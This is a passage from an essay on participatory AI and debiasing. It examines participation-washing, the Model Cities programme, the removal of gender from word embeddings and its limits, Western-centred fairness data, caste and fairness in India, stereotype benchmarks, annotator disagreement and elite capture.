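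*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey of 131 participatory AI projects, found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it. This more encouraging result does not show that practice has improved since 2023, because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work. Those criteria exclude many of the weak cases that Delgado and colleagues counted. Both surveys found that participants rarely help develop the model itself.

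### Replies to the charge

Consultation can change a design even when participants have no formal power. In Denver, Model Cities planners assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in how to spend their money. Residents explained that the shops gave credit and were often the only places nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions.

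This is a strong argument for asking people, but the Denver planners were mistaken about a fact and lost little by admitting it. Information has less effect when acting on it would mean the organiser giving up something important. One person Kallina and colleagues interviewed found serious risks to a vulnerable group, and management cared only about possible bad press. Amsterdam took its Participation Council's advice on variables but not its advice to stop.

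Another reply is that demanding full control may end participation altogether. Many of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted to avoid tokenism but felt unable to do deeper engagement well. If everything short of full control counts as a sham, a cautious company may decide to consult nobody. Full control is also sometimes inappropriate. *The Right to AI* (2025) notes that healthcare and criminal justice may need technical oversight and legal accountability, and Birhane and colleagues argue that participation run by private bodies can't replace democratic politics. A panel with full control over a police model, for example, would still lack the authority of a legislature.

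The worry is reasonable, but organisers can share some power without giving it all away. A company could let a panel veto the choice of fairness metric and keep every other decision. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees said that full participation would mean people coming to the office and making every decision. The researchers call this a straw man that helps to justify weaker forms of participation. The same interviewee defended two-hour sessions as "better than nothing", which is true only if the alternative is nothing. If a company uses a session to avoid negotiating with an organised group, the session leaves that group worse off.

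Some affected people also don't want the work of participating. Arnstein quotes a woman who was tired of surveys because the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone, and describes residents who attended three to five meetings a week. More participation can burden people who have little time. Paid representatives can relieve them of the work, but an organiser shouldn't treat affected people's absence as approval, because refusing to take part can be a protest, as Birhane and colleagues point out.

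### Checks for real influence

Outsiders can't see an organiser's intentions, but they can ask what changed because people took part. Comparing each request with what the organiser did about it and why is more useful than listing changes, which the organiser may have planned anyway. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger" to record people's contributions and their influence on the system over time, even when the supplier changes. The importance of the changes matters more than their number, so one new decision threshold may outweigh ten improvements to a menu. A lack of changes doesn't prove participation-washing, because participants may have liked the plan.

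Knowing who could reject which decisions, and until when, also helps in recognising participation-washing. In Philadelphia, a residents' organisation won five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee. Officials could not send a plan to the city council until they had settled any disagreements with the residents. The council kept a final veto under federal law, so a right to reject decisions can be valuable even if it isn't absolute. For a model, that right should last until participants have seen the test results. Otherwise they have to approve a standard before they know how it affects them.

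Outsiders can also check who was paid, and for what. The Philadelphia organisation received more than $20,000 a month, paid its leaders $7 per meeting, and hired its own planners and organisers. Independent staff may matter more than the fees. In Providence, Black residents asked why four of six new playgrounds were going to the white half of a mixed neighbourhood. A city official answered with technical details about land costs, and the residents gave in, although federal observers could see fairer options. A panel without its own data scientist would be just as helpless if a company claimed that no fairer model was possible. Pay can also be used to silence critics. Arnstein reports that some mayors boasted in private of hiring militant Black leaders to muzzle them, so outsiders should ask whether payment continues when participants object.

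The organiser should also disclose who chose the participants and whom they answer to. Hand-picked individuals are easy to outvote or replace, whereas representatives chosen by an organised group have to explain themselves to its members. Even then, some people may be unrepresented. A government study of Model Cities in 1968 found that the residents involved came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class and were unlikely to reflect the views of the unemployed, the young or the very poor. Participants should be free to publish their own account, because an organiser's summary can leave out their objections.

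The hardest check to fake is what the organiser did after participants refused. The organiser gives up nothing when participants agree, so agreement shows little about who had power. After a refusal, the organiser might have stopped, changed the plan, negotiated, or looked for other participants who would agree. If nobody refused, outsiders can ask what the rules would have required the organiser to do if someone had. An elected body may be right to override a refusal, but it should then defend the decision as its own and not cite the people who refused as evidence of public support.

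## How debiasing can install another narrow standard

Giving participants real power doesn't guarantee a good standard, because the people who hold the power may be few and may think alike. The same goes for engineers, judges and committee members. This suggests an argument against debiasing itself:

1. Nobody can correct a system's bias without a norm for what unbiased output looks like.
2. That norm comes from particular people.
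3. Those people are few, and they resemble one another in ways that affect their judgment.
4. They or their employers present the corrected system as neutral.
5. Debiasing therefore replaces one narrow standard with another and hides the change.

By definition, correcting bias requires a norm, and somebody has to supply it. Whether the people who supply it are alike, and whether anyone passes their norm off as neutral, are empirical questions whose answers vary by case. Any similarity among them matters only if it affects the judgments they make. Five engineers from the same town could probably set a sound standard for detecting potholes, but they might be poor judges of which jokes insult immigrants.

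### Removing gender from word embeddings

An early and influential attempt to debias language technology shows in detail where a norm comes from. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with related meanings get similar vectors, and the difference between two vectors can capture a relationship. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen".

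Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied an embedding that was trained on Google News articles and represents each word as 300 numbers. The embedding completed the analogy in the title with "homemaker".

To remove such associations, they first looked for gender in the numbers. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences varied, partly because words have several meanings, but a single direction accounted for most of the variation. They called this the gender direction, g, and used it to define bias:

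DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

N is the set of words that ought to be neutral, |N| is the number of words in it, and the sum runs over every word w in the set. The cosine is 0 if a word has no component along the gender direction, and 1 or −1 if it lies entirely along that direction. The exponent c sets the strictness. With c = 1, a slight lean towards one gender counts slightly, while with c = 0 any lean counts as much as a complete one. The researchers got 0.08 for 327 occupations with c = 1, and took this as confirmation that many occupations had a substantial gender component.

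The correction subtracts the gender component from each neutral word's vector and rescales the rest back to length 1. For example, if an embedding had two numbers per word, the first measuring gender, "nurse" might be (0.6, 0.8). Removing the gender component leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling gives (0, 1).

A further step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word is equally far from both. "Babysit" is then no closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". This also removes some useful distinctions, because "grandfather" is also a verb applied to regulations and "grandmother" is not.

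### The word list and the raters

Debiasing a word embedding requires someone to decide which words should be neutral. Bolukbasi and colleagues started with 26,377 common words and picked out those whose dictionary definitions contained terms such as "female" or "husband". They then reviewed these by hand and kept 218 that could stay gendered. A program trained on that list extended it to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

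The researchers call the choice of words "subjective", and the list supports this. It includes "queen" and "father", but also "handyman", "feminism", "dowry" and "diva", which keep their gender associations. "Beard" is included although, as the researchers note, some women have beards. "Rabbi" is not, and they mention that Reform Jewish congregations recognise female rabbis, but someone from an Orthodox congregation might have included it.

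The researchers tested the correction with U.S.-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ten workers judged each of the embedding's "she"-"he" analogies, and an analogy counted as stereotyped if at least five of them said it was. Of the top 150 analogies, 19% were stereotyped before the correction and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the corrected one completed it with "physician". The corrected embedding did about as well as the original on standard tests of word meaning.

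The researchers deliberately chose similar raters because they wanted consistent answers and knew that culture heavily influences what people see as a stereotype. Asking Americans is a sensible way to find out what Americans regard as a stereotype. But the researchers then recommended using the debiased embedding as much as possible. They did not limit this advice to American uses, although people in many countries use English-language software.

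The researchers published the word list and the questionnaires and acknowledged that the choice was subjective, so the charge of false neutrality fits them poorly. It better fits a developer who downloads vectors labelled "debiased" without looking at the appendix.

### The bias that remained

The formula was also narrow because it measured only one form of bias. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and sorted the words' corrected vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and used it to predict whether 4,000 others were male-biased or female-biased. It was right 88.9% of the time after the correction, compared with 98.3% before it and 50%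 for random guessing.

The correction changes how each word relates to "he" and "she" but leaves most relationships between other words intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens CVs could learn from such cues to favour men without using any explicitly gendered words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the method mostly hides the bias.

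That may be too harsh, because some of the clustering has nothing to do with stereotypes. Their most male-biased words include "rookie", "teammates" and "training camp", which would be close together in any embedding that represents sports vocabulary well. Bolukbasi and colleagues had discussed this kind of indirect bias but had no ground truth for how much of the similarity between two words was due to gender. Still, an embedding that scores zero on the formula can contain a lot of information about gender, so calling it "debiased" would mislead anyone who took the word literally.

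### Whose data fairness researchers use

Showing that the people who define fairness are generally alike takes more than one case. *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at the leading conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in AI. ("WEIRD" is short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label for the people psychologists usually study.) Of these papers, 84% used only Western participants, including 63% that used only Americans, although Western countries have less than 12% of the world's population. Another 7% used only non-Western participants.

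Most of these "participants" never gave an opinion about fairness, because 90 of the 128 papers used only ready-made datasets. The COMPAS court records appear in 21 papers, and the German credit records that the Glasgow studies used appear in 13. The figures therefore mainly measure whose data researchers use to test their methods. The 128 papers are only 31% of the conference's output, because the analysis excluded papers without human data or a clear country.

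The choice of data still limits the standard. Researchers can't use American court records to test whether a method reduces caste bias, so those who rely on these records may never find out that the method fails to do so.

### American categories in India

For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. They found that familiar ways of looking for bias often do not work in India.

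| Choice | Usual Western approach | Difficulty in India |
|---|---|---|
| Groups to compare | Race and gender | Caste and religion also divide people, and names can reveal both |
| Postcode as a sign of group | Past segregation left fairly uniform districts | Slums and expensive houses often share a postcode |
| Skin tone as a sign of group | Corresponds to race | The link to Indian groups is weaker |
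| Remedies | The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas | The constitution provides for quotas, called reservations |

The last row is the most serious problem for anyone who wants a single global standard. Nearly all the interviewees discussed reservations as a possible model for algorithmic fairness. An American court might strike down a hiring model that reserved places by group, while an Indian public employer might need such a model.

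Retraining a model on local data does not automatically remove bias. Police in eight Indian states use facial recognition software from a company that tried to reduce a Western model's bias by retraining it on photographs of Indian film stars. Film stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, conventionally attractive and able-bodied, so the correction replaced one unrepresentative set of faces with another.

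Leaving debiasing decisions to local engineers doesn't help much if they come from a small elite. Several interviewees described Indian AI engineers as largely men from privileged castes and classes, and one asked, "Then it becomes fairness for who?" These accounts come from people who had seen the effects of discrimination, not from a survey of engineers, so they can't show how common the problem is.

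### Who labels stereotypes

Developers increasingly measure bias in language models with benchmarks, which have their own standards. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez et al., 2021) examined four benchmarks for stereotyping and found that they often did not state clearly what they measured, so a good score may not show that a model has met any definite standard.

Newer datasets cover many more languages, but their raters and comparison groups have not always become more varied. *StereoTales* (2026) tests 23 models in ten languages, with prompts that its creators translated by hand and adapted to local culture, but all 247 of its human raters were from the UK. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) collects 500 items per category from each country it covers, but it still compares women with men, White people with Black people, and Christians with Muslims. It describes these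 as the pairs it tested, not as a complete list of identities.

A test can also narrow the standard by leaving out stereotypes that don't fit its method. The SHADES dataset contains 304 stereotypes in 16 languages, with human judgments of how valid each one is in different languages and regions. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) tests models on it by swapping one group for another in the same sentence. The swap doesn't work for "Working women can't be good mothers", a belief that loses many women jobs, because putting men in the sentence means changing "mothers" as well. The method therefore drops such sentences, leaving 194 stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese.

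Some projects recruit people from the places concerned, as the title of *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025) indicates. But *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites a recent survey that found that testing was still concentrated in a limited set of languages and that experiments on correcting bias across languages were even rarer.

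### Whether different raters would give different answers

Who labels stereotypes matters more when people disagree about them. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators judged texts for their use of African American Language, a variety of English, and for whether they seemed to reinforce stereotypes. Kappa measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.75 on a yes-or-no version of the dialect question but 0.009 on the stereotype question. The stereotype figure seems to rest on few texts, but it suggests that a benchmark built from stereotype labels could change a lot with different annotators.

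Recruiting a more varied group may not fix this. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators, reports that their disagreements about subjects such as toxicity often reflect their social perspectives, but that demographic traits do not consistently explain disagreements on less socially charged tasks. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) also describes the evidence as mixed, with some studies finding almost no significant differences by gender.

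Members of the same community also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) is about reclaimed language, slurs that the people they target have begun to use themselves, and its title refers to communities' "heterogeneous attitudes". A developer who asked a few gay men whether a chatbot may use a reclaimed slur could get a confident answer that many other gay men reject.

The evidence that standard-setters resemble one another in ways that matter is strong for some judgments and weak for others. Nationality affects whether someone notices caste, but a demographically mixed panel may still share an assumption about money or education that demographic data would not show.

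### Elite capture

Community processes can also install a narrow standard. The philosopher Olúfémi O. Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, describes elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged people control its political agenda and resources. He writes that the common advice to listen to those most affected by an injustice usually means, in practice, deferring to whichever member of the group is already present.

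Táíwò argues that getting into an influential room usually takes education, money or contacts, which the people worst affected by an injustice tend to lack. Those who get in are there partly because they differ from the people they are supposed to represent. He gives himself as an example. A white journalist once offered to hand him a story about poor communities because she did not know what it was like to be Black, but he was a professor who had not grown up in a poor community. If he had, he thinks, the call would probably not have happened.

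The same filter applies when a city recruits migrants for a panel on its welfare model. The city could truthfully report that migrants had approved its fairness metric even if those who struggle most with the forms had never heard of the panel. This risk is separate from adaptive preferences, because a well-off spokesperson may expect a great deal for people like himself and not know what others need.

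How a spokesperson was selected doesn't show that she is wrong, and Táíwò accepts that the person others defer to may well know more than anyone else present. A lawyer can represent clients whose lives are nothing like hers if they can instruct and dismiss her. So it may matter more whether a representative is accountable to the group than whether she resembles its typical member.

Táíwò prefers building new institutions to deferring to people in existing ones. When the water in Flint, Michigan, became discoloured in 2014, the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch to the new water source was African-American, like many residents, but this did not protect them. Residents worked with scientists, handed out sample kits and showed that the agency's report was wrong. A similar effort to check an automated system would need access to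 the system's results.

### Three replies

Leaving the data alone would also keep a narrow standard, that of the people who produced it. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that one might have expected little bias in their embedding because many of the texts behind it came from professional journalists. When Sambasivan and colleagues wrote, about half of India's population had no internet access, so data from online activity left those people out. Many of their interviewees worried that women's safety apps relied on middle-class users, who tended to apply the label "unsafe" to slums, Muslim areas and the neighbourhoods of Dalits, the people whom the caste system treats as lowest.

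An uncorrected system can also make things worse. Suppose two computer science doctoral students have web pages that are identical except for the names, Mary and John. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a search engine using the original embedding could rank John's page higher, making Mary harder to find. Doing nothing is therefore not neutral, but this doesn't show that any particular correction is an improvement. Someone still has to compare how the two narrow standards affect people.

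A partial standard can also be useful if its creators state it. Gonen and Goldberg could show what the embedding correction missed because its creators had published a definition, a method and the corrected vectors. Nobody wrote down the standard implicit in thousands of news articles, so critics had to reconstruct it before they could object. However, showing that a definition is flawed doesn't give critics the power to change it.

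Some norms have wide support. In *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026), three native speakers each of English, Spanish and Italian labelled the stereotypes in 496 hateful messages, with substantial to good agreement. They could identify a stereotype in at least 453 messages in each language. Agreement was much better than in the study of African American Language, probably in part because openly hateful messages leave less room for interpretation.

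People who agree on clear cases of unfairness can still disagree about others. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a study of children in seven countries, including India, Senegal and the United States. Children in all seven came to dislike receiving less than another child, but Western children were more likely to dislike receiving more. A worldwide standard could use the shared norm to let people complain about their own treatment, but not to decide how much the better-off should give up.

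### Narrow standards and unexamined ones

Being narrow and being unexamined are different faults in a standard, though critics often raise them together. A standard is narrow if it reflects the judgment of a few similar people, and unexamined if nobody has stated it clearly and tested what it does.

The embedding correction set a narrow standard because it relied on a handmade list and American raters, but the standard was explicit and other researchers tested it. The wish to keep gender out of a model's training data, which was common in the last Glasgow study, has the opposite problem. Many people probably share it, but few of them will have seen a model trained that way turn out to be biased anyway. Google's image generator arguably had both problems, since a few developers chose the range of people it showed and overlooked historical scenes.

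The remedy for a narrow standard is to involve people whose circumstances differ in ways that matter to the decision, or to use the standard only where it fits. An American word list, for example, may be adequate for an American product. An unexamined standard needs a written definition, tests on groups its creators did not have in mind, and critics with access to the results. Adding people who share the same misunderstanding would only make the standard look better supported.

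The remedies can also conflict. People agree more easily on vague wording, as when the American public asked Anthropic for a balanced chatbot, but vague wording is hard to test. If the European committee on AI standards admitted more migrants' groups and disability groups, it could produce a text that they all accept because it names no metric. An outsider would then find it harder to show that a biased system had broken the standard than if a small group of engineers had set a numerical limit.
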